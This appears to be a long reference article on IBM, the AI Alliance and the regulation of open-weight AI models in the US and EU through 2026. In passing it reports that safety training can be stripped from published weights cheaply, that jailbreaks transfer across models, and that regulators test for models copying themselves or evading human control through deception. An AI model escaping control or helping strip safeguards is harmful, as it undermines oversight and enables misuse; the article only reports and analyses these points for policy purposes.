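# IBM, the AI Alliance and the regulation of open-weight AI models

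## Open weights and the rules proposed for them

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose weights the public can download. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they determine its output. Anyone who has them can run the model and alter it. The models behind ChatGPT stay on their developer's servers, where the developer can watch for abuse and cut off a user. A developer that has published the weights cannot do either, so from 2023 on, officials in Washington and Brussels asked whether powerful open-weight models need special rules.

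IBM favors what it calls precision regulation, meaning rules for specific uses of AI according to their risk. It opposes any requirement that developers get a government license to build or release a model. IBM backed the open-source operating system Linux in the 1990s, and O'Brien (2023), in *Meta and IBM face off against Google and Microsoft*, traced its stance on AI partly to its commercial rivalry with Microsoft from that period.

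On December 5, 2023, IBM and Meta, which develops the Llama models, launched the AI Alliance to promote open AI development. More than 50 founding members and collaborators joined them, including AMD, Intel, Hugging Face, NASA, CERN and many universities. In its launch statement, the AI Alliance promised to pursue technical projects and to inform policymakers about "precision regulation for AI", a phrase that comes from IBM. Sriram Raghavan, a vice president at IBM Research, has made the technical arguments for IBM's position on open models.

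### What changes when weights become public

A language model answers a prompt by putting it through a very long series of calculations, and the weights are the numbers in those calculations. During training, the developer runs many examples through the model and adjusts the weights until the output improves. Most of the cost of a model comes from finding good values for the weights, but the finished weights are as easy to copy as any other large file.

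The fullest official account of what happens after a model's weights are published is *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department. It first describes how people can adapt the model. Anyone who has the weights can fine-tune it, which means continuing its training on a smaller set of new data, such as text in a language missing from the original data. Some techniques need no new data. Quantization stores the weights less precisely so that the model runs on cheaper hardware, pruning removes some of the weights, and merging combines several models into one. All of this takes much less skill, money and computing power than training a model from scratch, and NTIA expected the gap to grow.

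Developers usually train models to refuse dangerous requests, but a user with the weights can remove this safeguard through further training and share the altered copy. Closed models have a similar problem. People find prompts, known as jailbreaks, that get past the refusals, and some companies let customers fine-tune a closed model through an application programming interface (API), the interface outside software uses to send requests to the model. NTIA nonetheless judged that open-weight models have significantly fewer safeguards overall.

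After releasing the weights, the developer also can no longer control the model or see how it is used, and it cannot undo the release. A hosting site such as Hugging Face can delete its copy, but people who have already downloaded the weights can share them by other means. The French company Mistral AI released its model Mixtral 8x7b through BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol designed so that no single party controls distribution.

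Users can run an open-weight model on their own machines or on rented ones, so a hospital or a bank can use it on confidential records without sending them to the developer. For the same reason, the developer cannot see when somebody uses the model to write malicious software. A rule that restores monitoring is therefore likely to take away some of that privacy. Very large or heavily used models, however, tend to run in commercial data centers, where legal tools such as takedown requests are easier to use than against a small model on a laptop.

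"Open-weight" is a narrower term than "open-source", though people often use the two interchangeably. In software, open source means that anyone may examine, modify and build on the code. An AI model has more parts (weights, training code, training data, documentation), and a developer can publish some and withhold the rest. O'Brien reported that computer scientists disagree about which parts and license terms make a model open-source. A user who has only the weights can run and fine-tune a model but cannot inspect its training data or repeat its training. Axios' *Open source AI fights back* (2023) reported the complaint that Meta's models, the best known in the Alliance's camp, were not open enough because of license restrictions.

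Developers also have options between open and closed release. They can give weights only to vetted researchers, or release a model in stages so that problems show up before access widens. They can publish the weights under a license that forbids certain uses, although NTIA noted that such terms can be hard to enforce.

### The United States: a study and a reporting threshold

President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI on October 30, 2023. Its term for the models of most concern was "dual-use foundation model". Under the definition in the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), such a model:

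- learns from broad data, generally by self-supervision (predicting parts of the data, without human labels);
- has at least tens of billions of parameters, a count that roughly equals the number of weights;
- works across a wide range of contexts; and
- performs at a high level, or would after easy modification, on tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy, public health or safety.

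The order gave three examples of such tasks: making it substantially easier for non-experts to create chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; automatically finding and exploiting software flaws for powerful cyberattacks; and evading human control through deception. A model still met the definition if it had technical safeguards. That clause and the one on easy modification fit open weights closely, because a user who has the weights can remove the safeguards.

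The order required companies to report on large models, which it defined by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. Until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions, the requirement covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if it was trained mainly on biological sequence data. The order also required reports on computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second. A cluster that size running continuously at full capacity would reach the 10^26 threshold in 10^6 seconds, or about eleven and a half days. Companies had to report models above the thresholds to the government but did not have to ask permission.

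Biden's order gave the Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, until July 2024 to consult on open weights and report back with advice. The order acknowledged that publishing weights could greatly help innovation, but it also warned of serious dangers to security, for instance because users can strip out a model's safeguards. NTIA took on the work and published a request for comment in the Federal Register (2024) on February 26, with comments due by March 27.

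The request had nine numbered questions, most of them in several parts. NTIA asked what "widely available" should mean, and whether it could be defined by a number of recipients, such as 10,000 or a million. It also asked how long open models take to match closed ones, and how their risks compare with those of closed models and other software. The risk an open-weight model adds to what closed models and existing tools, such as web search, already allow is called marginal risk. NTIA also asked whether anyone could regain control of weights already in circulation, and at what cost, whether hosting services should carry models that fail safety standards, and who should write those standards.

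NTIA asked whether a threshold such as 10^26 operations would remain a useful measure of risk in the long term, particularly for models with open weights. Elsewhere in the request, it gave the falling amount of computing power needed to fine-tune these models as a reason for doubt. A threshold on the original training run measures the computing power the developer used, but someone who alters the published model may need only a tiny fraction of that.

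On April 5, NTIA (2024) announced that it had received 332 written comments. IBM was among the respondents. The agency's July report recommended monitoring the risks without restricting open weights for the time being.

Executive Order 14148 rescinded the order on January 20, 2025, the day Donald Trump returned to office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The rescinded order's definition and 10^26 threshold lost their force as a result. Trump's own order on advanced AI, Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, creates a category of "covered frontier models" for national security oversight. Under the order, this oversight is voluntary and does not include licensing or clearance before release.

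### The European Union: a partial exemption

Negotiators were nearing a deal on the EU's AI Act when IBM and Meta launched the AI Alliance in the first week of December 2023. O'Brien reported that they were still arguing over whether to exempt "free and open-source AI components" from rules for commercial models. The Act, which entered into force on August 1, 2024, partially exempts open-source models, except for the most capable ones.

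The Act's relevant rules apply to general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and be built into many products. In guidelines that do not bind the courts, the Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. That is roughly the compute used to train a model with one billion parameters, which is small by current standards, so the rules cover many more models than the American order did.

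The European Commission's *Article 53*, the provision as it stood on July 27, 2026, contains the basic duties and the exemption. The European Commission's *General FAQ* adds the duty to appoint an EU representative and the further duties for models with systemic risk. Together they produce this scheme:

| Duty of the provider | Closed model, no systemic risk | Open-source model, no systemic risk | Any model with systemic risk |
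|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for authorities | Yes | Exempt | Yes |
| Documentation for companies that build on the model | Yes | Exempt | Yes |
| EU representative, if the provider is outside the EU | Yes | Exempt | Yes |
| Policy on complying with copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Model evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity | No | No | Yes |

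To qualify for the exemption, a provider must release the model under a free and open-source license that allows people to access, use, modify and distribute it. The provider must also publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and use. The Commission adds that the provider must not monetize the model. The provider does not have to publish the training data, so a model can count as open-source under the Act even though many computer scientists would call it only open-weight. A downloadable model can fall outside the exemption if its license restricts modification or redistribution.

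The right-hand column of the table depends on a second compute threshold. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", which the Commission takes to mean capabilities matching or exceeding those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. A provider whose model reaches the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks and may argue that the model does not carry systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, and all these rules apply whether or not the weights are published.

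These duties mostly do not apply to people who adapt someone else's open model. Under the Commission's interpretation, they become providers only if their changes use more than a third of the original training compute. Even then, they have to document only those changes. This spares thousands of small developers, but it also means that someone who strips the safeguards from a published model using little compute will usually not count as a provider.

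### What applies in late 2026

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025, to models placed on the market from that date. Providers of older models have until August 2, 2027. The Commission's AI Office, which supervises the rules, could not enforce them until August 2, 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), in the law firm newsletter WSGR Data Advisor, gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The AI Office can also demand information, obtain access to a model for testing and require a provider to reduce the model's risks.

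In serious cases the European Commission can ask a provider to withdraw or recall a model. This is straightforward for a closed model. The provider of an open-weight model could stop distributing the files, but copies that users have already downloaded would still work. The European rules therefore have most effect on an open-weight model before its release, through the duties to evaluate it and mitigate its risks.

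The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments in force since July 27, 2026, postponed the main requirements for high-risk AI systems, such as those in sensitive fields, to December 2027 and August 2028. It did not change the Act's general-purpose duties or their enforcement date. But one amendment affects open releases. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) bans the marketing of AI systems that foreseeably generate sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, if the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. When people get around those safeguards, the corrective steps expected of the provider depend partly on how it distributed the system, and the recitals specifically mention open-source releases.

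The AI Office prefers to begin with what it calls technical compliance dialogues, but it has also started to use its formal powers. It made its first formal requests to model providers on August 24, 2026, three weeks after the powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

The 10^25 threshold is the least settled part of the scheme. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably pass it within months, and that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it. The Act directs the Commission to amend the figure when technical progress makes that necessary, but the Commission had not committed to doing so, and the July text still had 10^25. The threshold matters more to developers of open-weight models than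 to their closed competitors, because an open-source model that exceeds it loses its exemption from the ordinary documentation duties in addition to taking on the systemic-risk duties that apply to any model above the threshold.

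## IBM's case for regulating uses of AI and against licensing models

IBM called for precision regulation in 2020, more than two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. It later extended this approach to general-purpose models and open weights. IBM has accepted some duties for model developers, but it objects most firmly to rules that require them to ask for permission.

### The 2020 proposal

IBM set out the approach in *Precision Regulation for Artificial Intelligence*, a paper by Ryan Hagemann and Jean-Marc Leclerc, who ran its policy unit. They thought that AI had spread to too many industries for one set of rules to fit them all. They proposed five duties for companies:

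- Appoint a lead AI ethics official who answers for compliance.
- Assess each system's potential for harm and, for high-risk uses, keep detailed records that others can audit.
- Disclose the purpose of an AI system to consumers and businesses, without having to reveal source code or trade secrets.
- Explain how a system reached a conclusion that could significantly affect someone, and keep audit trails for its input and training data.
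- Test systems for bias and security, both before and after putting them to use.

These duties would grow with the risk. A company would judge that risk from the system's intended use, how automated it is and how heavily the end user relies on it. A low-risk system might need only a brief assessment and no disclosure.

The paper divided companies into "providers", which contribute research, tools and APIs, and "owners", which train, control or operate the models in commercial use. A company could be both. The split was meant to give each duty to whoever had the most control over the harm. It suited a market in which a bank used a supplier's tools to train its own credit model. With a general-purpose model, the supplier does most of the training and the bank only adapts the result, so the company that trains a model is often not the one that uses it. IBM later used the terms "creators" and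 "deployers" instead.

Hagemann and Leclerc wanted much of this to rest on voluntary standards. They asked governments to work through existing standards bodies, such as NIST in the United States, and to give companies that certified their compliance some protection from liability. They thought companies could test their systems properly without "new and potentially cumbersome AI-specific regulatory requirements".

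The paper also cited a poll, commissioned by IBM, of 3,259 adults in the United States and six European countries. In it, 62 percent of Americans and 70 percent of Europeans preferred precision regulation, while fewer than 10 percent in either region supported "broad regulation". The paper left out the exact question, which is in Morning Consult's *Technology Regulation, Climate Change, and AI* (2020). The question was about technology in general, and it defined broad regulation as an approach that "bans the use of the entire technology". Respondents could choose a ban, precision regulation or "don't know", and 31 percent of Americans did not know. Licensing was not an option, so the poll cannot show that the public prefers use-based rules to licenses. It is better evidence that people wanted some regulation of AI, which 60 percent of Americans and 70 percent of Europeans supported.

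### Montgomery and Altman before the Senate

On May 16, 2023, Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee alongside OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and the AI researcher Gary Marcus. In her written statement, *Testimony of Christina Montgomery, Chief Privacy and Trust Officer, IBM* (2023), she compared AI to a wrench. People can use a wrench to assemble a desk or build an airplane, but the rules for each product depend on its use, not on the wrench. She called it "a serious error" to regulate generative AI apart from its applications, as some people wanted to do.

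Montgomery asked Congress to put the strictest rules on the riskiest uses and to define clearly which uses those are. Companies would have to tell consumers when they are dealing with an AI system and, for high-risk uses, assess the system's impact, including by testing for bias.

IBM also wanted some rules for models themselves. One of her proposals was that the law should make developers disclose technical information about how they built a model, how well it performs and what data they trained it on. A developer could owe this information before anyone had decided what to use the model for.

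The transcript in the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 118-037* shows that Altman wanted the law to go much further. He proposed a new agency that would license any AI effort "above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the license away. A model would have to pass safety tests before release, for example on whether it could copy itself and escape its developer's control, and independent auditors would check the results. He said training compute would be the easiest threshold, but he preferred one based on capabilities, such as the ability to help create new biological agents.

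Senator Lindsey Graham asked Montgomery whether the country needed such an agency. "I don't think so", she replied, arguing that existing regulators could act within their own fields. When he asked whether developers should need a license, she answered, "some of them, potentially, yes". She later told Senator Cory Booker that she could "absolutely" imagine a need for a nimble agency to monitor AI. In these answers, she was more open to Altman's plan than IBM would be in its later statements.

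In June, Montgomery answered further questions from senators in writing. *Responses to Questions for Christina Montgomery* (Montgomery, 2023) lists the rules that IBM supported. IBM wanted a way to identify harms that existing regulators could not remedy, and it wanted federal law to override state laws on the same concerns. The list included neither a license nor a new agency.

In the written answers, IBM also opposed a private right of action, which would let individuals sue over violations, and left enforcement to regulators with technical expertise. At the hearing, however, Montgomery had replied "Yes, that's exactly right" when Senator Richard Blumenthal suggested that her support for a duty of care fit the idea of a private right of action. She had also agreed with Senator Chris Coons that the existing regulators lacked resources and many of the legal powers they needed. Unless Congress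 supplied these, the rules IBM wanted would be hard to enforce.

IBM wanted AI companies to bear some liability. Montgomery thought courts could settle most liability questions under existing common law. She opposed extending Section 230 to AI. That law shields online platforms from liability for much of what their users post.

### One model, several uses

Suppose a company downloads an open-weight model and uses the same weights to rank job applicants and to summarize internal memos.

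Under Montgomery's proposals, the hiring system would count as high-risk. The company would have to assess its impact, test it for bias and keep monitoring it. If the model ranked women below equally qualified men, the company would have to correct the problem or stop using the system for hiring. Existing discrimination law would apply as well. As Montgomery told the senators, "AI is not a shield", and an employer is responsible for a discriminatory decision whether a person or a tool made it. The office manager summarizing memos would have few or no new duties.

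Licensing the model would instead require the developer to satisfy an agency before release, probably without knowing that this company would use the model for hiring. Even a careful general test could miss a bias that appears only with the company's own job descriptions and applicants. IBM's approach has a clear advantage for this kind of harm because it puts the duty on the employer, which regulators can identify and which can test the system in its actual setting.

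The advantage largely disappears if a third person downloads the same model, removes its safeguards and uses it to write malicious software. That use is already illegal, but a criminal will not file an impact assessment, and the authorities may not learn of it until after the damage. At the hearing, Senator Mazie Hirono raised the similar problem that a person can ask the same tool for a joke or for material to commit election fraud. She did not see how a use-based system would tell such requests apart, and expected Congress would have to do "a heck of a lot more" than look at uses.

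IBM's main answer was to study new risks as they appear. In IBM's *What policymakers need to know about foundation models*, Montgomery and two colleagues conceded that foundation models, the large models that developers can adapt to many tasks, could pose new risks and amplify old ones. They still wanted the law to be "technology neutral" and to focus on deployers, the companies that put AI systems to use. Such a law would cover the employer in the example but would do little against someone who hides what they are doing.

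### The argument against licenses

Arvind Krishna, IBM's chief executive, made the case against licensing most fully in a statement urging Congress and the administration to regulate AI. He argued that a licensing regime would raise costs, disadvantage smaller companies and open-source developers, and "cement the market power of a few players". He also warned of regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees.

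The argument starts with fixed costs. An applicant for a license would have to pay for tests, documents and lawyers, and much of the bill would be the same for a large company as for a small one. If the bill came to $5 million, a company with $10 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.05 percent of it on the license, while a startup with $10 million would spend half.

Licensing would also be harder for open developers because many of them give their models away and have no sales from which to recover the cost. Other people then alter those models and publish their own versions, and a licensing agency would have to decide whether each version needs a separate license. Many of these people could not afford to publish their work if it did, but without that requirement the original license would cover models that the agency has never examined.

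With fewer new competitors, the companies that already hold licenses would keep more of the market. They would also employ many of the people who understand the most advanced models, so the agency would probably consult these companies when writing its tests. The companies could then press for standards that suit their own products and that newcomers struggle to meet.

Supporters of licensing also took these dangers seriously. Marcus, who supported a licensing agency, told the senators that regulation could impose so much burden that "only the big players can do it". Altman also warned against burdens that OpenAI could handle but a smaller company could not. His solution was the threshold, which would exempt startups, independent researchers and most open-source developers from licensing.

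IBM's cost argument is weaker against a license of that kind. It still applies to anyone who wants to publish the weights of a very large model, and it would apply to more developers over time if Congress set a fixed compute threshold and training became cheaper.

Krishna also cited computer chips as a precedent. He wrote that the United States has never licensed the invention of new chips and instead regulates when, where and how people use them. The comparison supports his case against licensing invention, but it gives less support to a general rule against regulating technology. American export controls restrict advanced chips partly according to their performance, which is a property of the chip and not of its use.

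On December 5, 2023, the day it launched the AI Alliance with Meta, IBM published *Why We Must Protect an Open Innovation Ecosystem for AI*, a policy post by Joshua New of the IBM Policy Lab. Futurum Group's *The Push for Open Systems* reports the post's two recommendations. First, New urged policymakers to reject both a licensing regime and "regulating technology rather than its application", and to apply the same rules to an application whether the model behind it was open or closed. Second, he urged governments to actively support open development, for example by having the new AI safety institutes in Britain and the United States prioritize open access to safety research. The post did not repeat Montgomery's qualified support for licensing ("some of them, potentially, yes").

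Other technology companies disagreed. Blumenthal and Senator Josh Hawley had proposed a licensing regime under an independent oversight body, and Microsoft's *Developing and deploying AI responsibly* endorsed their framework. O'Brien observed that technology leaders were calling for regulation while lobbying for the new rules to favor them. This applies to IBM too. Krishna's statement promotes watsonx, an IBM platform that helps companies monitor and document their AI models, and rules that require such work would probably bring the platform customers.

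One can also accept IBM's objection to licenses without accepting the rest of its program. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers* (2024) argues that licensing would be impractical and anti-competitive, but it also calls for binding technical and behavioral standards and for a dedicated regulator to write and enforce them. Such standards could apply to models as well as to uses, so the case against licensing does not settle whether the law should regulate models in some other way.

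### IBM and the European rules

In Europe, IBM has accepted a law that regulates models without licensing them. At the 2023 hearing, while the EU was still negotiating its AI Act, Montgomery called the conception of the Act "very consistent" with precision regulation. She was referring to its risk categories, which ban a few uses outright and put strict rules on others. But the final Act also imposes duties on the providers of general-purpose models, whatever their customers use them for. These duties depart from IBM's advice to keep the law technology neutral and focused on deployers.

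IBM welcomed the Act anyway. Its position paper *Deutschlands Wettbewerbsfähigkeit bei KI sichern* ("Securing Germany's competitiveness in AI"), which is in the German parliament's lobby register, praises the Act's risk-based approach, its recognition of open source and its attention to the different roles of companies that build and use AI. The paper repeats Krishna's case against licensing almost word for word, but it does not object to the Act's duties on general-purpose models.

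Most of IBM's requests to the German government were about carrying out the Act. IBM supported the choice of the Federal Network Agency, the telecommunications regulator, to oversee the market, and asked the government to give the authorities enough staff, money and technical equipment. It also wanted trade secrets protected when companies show regulators technical details or source code. IBM argued that "many eyes" make open-source software more secure, and it encouraged the government to use more open-source AI in public administration.

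In the summer of 2025, IBM signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, while Meta, the other founder of the AI Alliance, declined. The code contains voluntary commitments on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, which providers can use to show that they comply with the Act. Meta's chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, announced in July that the company would not sign, saying that "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI" (Kroet, 2025, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*). Two weeks later, Kroet (2025) listed IBM among the first 26 or so signatories, along with Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the open-weight developer Mistral AI. The European Commission's own list of signatories also includes IBM but not Meta.

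IBM may have signed the code because it was a convenient way to comply with the Act, which also binds companies that do not sign. Its signature therefore does not show that it would have chosen these rules. Even so, IBM publicly committed itself to duties that apply to models, in a system that does not generally require a license before release. Meta also supported open weights but refused to sign, so that support did not determine a company's view of the European rules.

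### Security reviews in 2026

By the spring of 2026, the US government was reviewing models from Google, Microsoft and other companies for national-security risks. Krishna did not oppose these reviews when he discussed them in a Fox Business interview on May 5, which PYMNTS reported in *IBM CEO Calls for AI Regulation That Protects Innovation* (2026). He said the arrangement would serve everybody well if the government reached its judgment "within a few days or a few weeks", but that a "bloated bureaucracy" would hurt the United States in its race with other countries. For other risks, he kept to IBM's older position that existing rules in industries such as banking and health care already cover the use of AI.

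The government's role grew over the next two months. The voluntary framework in President Trump's June 2026 order would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. But on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes the result as licensing in practice.

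Krishna spoke before these events, so he was not endorsing them, though the 19 days for which Anthropic's models were unavailable fall within the "few weeks" he was prepared to accept. His remark is consistent with opposing licenses if developers can still release a model whatever the reviewers conclude. A short review of a few leading companies' models would also avoid most of the problems he had warned about. But if the government can block a release, the developer needs its permission, and the review is in effect a license, however quickly the government decides.

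His remark is harder to reconcile with precision regulation. A security review examines what a model can do, often before any customer has used it, so it regulates the technology itself, an approach New rejected in his 2023 post. The difference between regulating a technology and regulating its uses matters most for open weights. Nobody can recall published weights, so a government can stop a dangerous open-weight model only before its release, and a binding review at that point is effectively a license.

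## What IBM, the AI Alliance and Sriram Raghavan said about open weights

IBM opposes licensing and, separately, supports publishing model weights. Sriram Raghavan gave its reasons in two interviews when the AI Alliance launched in December 2023. He argued that "open" has several meanings that people need to define, and that researchers should develop safety tests together in public. He also thought it would be a mistake to respond to the risks of AI by leaving the technology to a few closed developers under heavy regulation.

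IBM and the Alliance made similar arguments to governments in 2024 and 2025. Both answered NTIA's questions about open weights and later wrote to the White House about its planned AI Action Plan. The Alliance also commented on draft guidance from NIST, the federal standards agency, and on a draft report about advanced models in California. Christina Montgomery signed IBM's letter to the White House, and the Alliance filed under its own name. Raghavan may have helped with some of this work, but the similar arguments are not evidence that he did, because Arvind Krishna and Joshua New also argued that heavy regulation would favor a few companies. The Alliance's federal comments include a notice that they do not reflect the views of any particular member, so they do not represent IBM's or Meta's position.

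### Degrees of openness

Lazzaro (2023) reports in *Meta and IBM’s new AI Alliance wants to redefine the ‘open’ debate* that Raghavan would not yet say how the Alliance defined "open". He saw "different levels of gradation" in the term and wanted a working group to define the levels and set standards for them. He also asked, "What is it that we should mandate is absolutely open?" He did not answer the question, but it suggests that developers might have to publish some things.

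A scale of this kind would help lawmakers. If a law exempts every "open" model from its duties, even those with secret training data and code, developers have little reason to disclose more than the weights.

Meta had a stake in how open source was defined. Lazzaro noted that researchers had called Meta's description of Llama 2 as open-source "contested, shallow, and borderline dishonest", and suggested that the company was trying to change the ideals of open source instead of adopting them.

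Fifteen months later, the Alliance still had no formal definition. In its comment to the White House, the AI Alliance (2025) said it was premature to adopt one while the technical community was still debating it. The comment used "open" for models whose weights are public under a permissive license that allows research and commercial use. A developer can meet that standard while keeping its training data and code secret. The standard also does not spell out a right to modify the model and pass it on, which the EU requires for its exemption. The Alliance may have thought that "permissive" covered this, but in a 2024 statement it had named Llama as an example of an open model, despite the restrictions in Meta's license.

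### Safety testing in the open

Raghavan told the news site VentureBeat that people should work together, in the open, on benchmarks for "what it means for models to behave safely". The interview is available in AIPressRoom's repost, *IBM, Meta launch AI Alliance with over 50 tech members*. The first of the AI Alliance's six areas of work covered benchmarks and a catalog of vetted safety tools. By March 2025, the Alliance had a taxonomy for evaluating AI, risk assessments for particular fields, and Safety BAT, an interactive leaderboard of benchmark results on Hugging Face.

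Anyone with API access to a closed model can run public benchmarks on it, so benchmarking does not require public weights. IBM made a stronger argument for access to weights in its March 2024 comment to NTIA. In a passage that NTIA quoted, IBM argued that AI safety can depend on outsiders being able to look for vulnerabilities and undesirable behavior, and that without "deep access", which includes the weights, their evaluations would be "severely limited in their effectiveness".

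There are good technical grounds for this claim. Someone testing a closed model can usually only send prompts and read the answers, which the developer may have filtered, and the developer may change the model between tests. A tester with the weights can keep the same version, trace the internal calculations behind an answer, and retrain the model to see whether its refusals hide a dangerous ability. The results can also help developers of closed models. NTIA cited a method for jailbreaking Llama 2 that also worked on GPT-4 and Claude.

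But developers can give testers the weights without publishing them. The research organization RAND told NTIA that controlled access could provide many of the benefits of public weights while reducing some of the risks. Another commenter, Anthony Barrett, thought that protected access for independent researchers could do the same for safety evaluation. IBM's argument therefore supports giving outsiders access to weights more than it supports publishing them. If the weights are public, though, the developer cannot shut out critics by choosing who tests its model.

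IBM's *RFI on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025), a letter to the White House, applied the company's "many eyes" argument about open-source software to AI models. The argument works for finding flaws but less well for patching them. When programmers fix a security hole in Linux, users install the update because the hole puts them at risk. Someone who uses a model to write malicious software would rather keep the version without the fix, and the developer cannot take it away.

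Safety benchmarks have a similar weakness, because they measure the model as the developer published it and users can alter it afterwards. NTIA cited a 2023 experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 for less than $200 while preserving its performance. A useful benchmark for open weights would also have to test altered copies. Raghavan did not say in either interview what a developer should do with a model that fails.

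### Competition and the cost of training

Raghavan told VentureBeat that he was not minimizing the risks of giving everyone indiscriminate access to models. He rejected "a proprietary, small group of institutions building models and then over-regulating", according to AIPressRoom's text of the interview. Talks about the Alliance had begun that summer, as developers were keeping more of their models closed and debates about AI risk seemed likely to hold back innovation. Raghavan called it a coincidence that the launch fell during the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act.

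IBM told NTIA that the "most obvious benefit" of an open ecosystem was a lower barrier to entry. It said small companies and research institutions could build competitive products without "steep, and potentially prohibitive, upfront costs". IBM used almost the same sentence in its letter to the White House a year later. NTIA put the cost of training GPT-4 at around $100 million. A startup that downloads a finished model avoids that kind of expense and can spend its money on adapting the model to its customers. The AI Alliance added that free models probably also push closed developers to lower their prices.

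This argument is strong for products built on AI models but weaker for the rest of the industry. Rishi Bommasani and colleagues told NTIA that open models can increase competition among such products but are unlikely to reduce concentration in computing and specialized hardware. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and two other groups pointed out that open models can compete only if somebody hosts them at the necessary scale, and that the big cloud companies are not obliged to. A startup that avoids the cost of training a model may still have to rent computing power from a company it hopes to compete with.

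The startup also depends on another company to keep paying for training and giving away the results. The ACLU and its partners warned NTIA that large developers might withdraw their commitments to openness after benefiting from them, knowing that smaller ones could not afford to take over. The Alliance has no evident way to prevent this, since its members choose and run their own projects. In his statement at the launch, Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, said that sharing tools and knowledge would help "whether models are shared openly or not", but he did not commit Meta to publishing its future models.

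### Marginal risk and the duties of developers

IBM and the AI Alliance put different weight on regulation in their comments to NTIA. According to the Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA’s AI Open Model Weights RFC*, which summarizes each comment in a sentence, IBM asked the agency to preserve and prioritize the benefits of open innovation for safety, competitiveness and transparency. The Alliance also stressed the benefits, but it wanted regulation shaped by independent research on how to measure the marginal risk of open models, along with frameworks for managing the risks.

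Many others, including Meta and Microsoft, asked NTIA to focus on marginal risk, although Microsoft had endorsed a licensing plan that IBM opposed. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an attacker would succeed 5 percent of the time using web search, 6 percent using a closed model and 8 percent using an open-weight model without its safeguards. The open model adds 2 percentage points to the risk from the closed one. Banning it would still leave the attacker a 6 percent chance of success with the closed model, so a regulator who considered only the 8 percent would overestimate the benefit of a ban.

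The result depends on what the regulator compares the model with. If new open models raise the attacker's chances to 10 percent the next year and 12 percent the year after, each adds only 2 points over the previous open model. But the attacker's chances are then more than double what they were with web search alone. A regulator who compared each model only with the previous one might never see a reason to act.

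The AI Alliance also asked NIST to adopt marginal risk as its standard. NIST had drafted guidance, AI 800-1, on managing the misuse of dual-use foundation models. The draft concentrated on a model's original developer, which has the most control over the model's capabilities, safeguards and availability. The Alliance replied that everyone who builds on a model or uses it should share the work of managing risk. It described seven steps a company takes to turn someone else's model into an application, from defining the task to monitoring the finished system, and noted that each step can create or reduce risks.

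The Alliance's example was a model that summarizes text. A bad summary of a restaurant's lunch options does little harm, but a bad summary of threats from a terrorist organization could do a great deal. As in Montgomery's argument for regulating uses of AI, the company deploying the model is often in a better position than its developer to prevent mistakes.

However, the example is about error, while the draft was about misuse. The AI Alliance wanted each duty to fall on whoever can best reduce the risk. When a terrorist runs the model on his own computer, there is no responsible deployer, so under that principle the duty falls on the developer.

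The Alliance objected more strongly to particular recommendations. The draft advised developers to be able to withdraw access to a model, monitor its use and moderate its behavior after release. A developer cannot do any of this once people have downloaded the weights, so anyone who followed the advice in full could not publish them. The Alliance suggested that others could take on some of these tasks. For instance, a cloud company could monitor customers who run an open model on its servers, but not people who run it on their own machines. The Alliance also objected that NIST expected developers to apply safety methods that do not yet exist, and asked the agency to recommend research on them first.

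The AI Alliance's *Feedback on the Draft Report by Joint California Policy Working Group* reuses the summarizing example, with a patient's symptoms instead of the terrorist threats. The Alliance asked the group to explain why California needed more AI regulation when existing laws already covered many areas. It also wanted the report to present open-source development as a way to address wider concerns about AI, not only as a matter of transparency.

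The group had also asked where scientists were struggling to reach a consensus. The AI Alliance responded with a list of open models or projects for computer code, semiconductors, materials, biomedicine and the study of Earth. IBM had built or helped to build three of the five. Lazzaro reported that Raghavan hoped the debate would extend beyond language models to uses such as scientific discovery, and the list fits that hope. It is also good evidence that open weights help researchers. But it has little bearing on the most advanced general models, which were the group's subject. California could restrict those without affecting a model that NASA and IBM built to study Earth.

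### What they asked of the White House

IBM wrote to the White House on February 28, 2025, and the Alliance followed on March 14. Both wanted the government to promote American open models at home and abroad, but IBM asked for more changes to the law.

| Issue | IBM | AI Alliance |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Hardware only, not weights or software | None on open models |
| State AI laws | Congress should override them | No position |
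| Third-party audits | Should not be mandatory | No position |
| Government use of AI | Expand it through commercially hosted platforms | Give priority to open models where feasible |
| National AI Research Resource, a shared pool of computing power and data | Fund it | Make it permanent |

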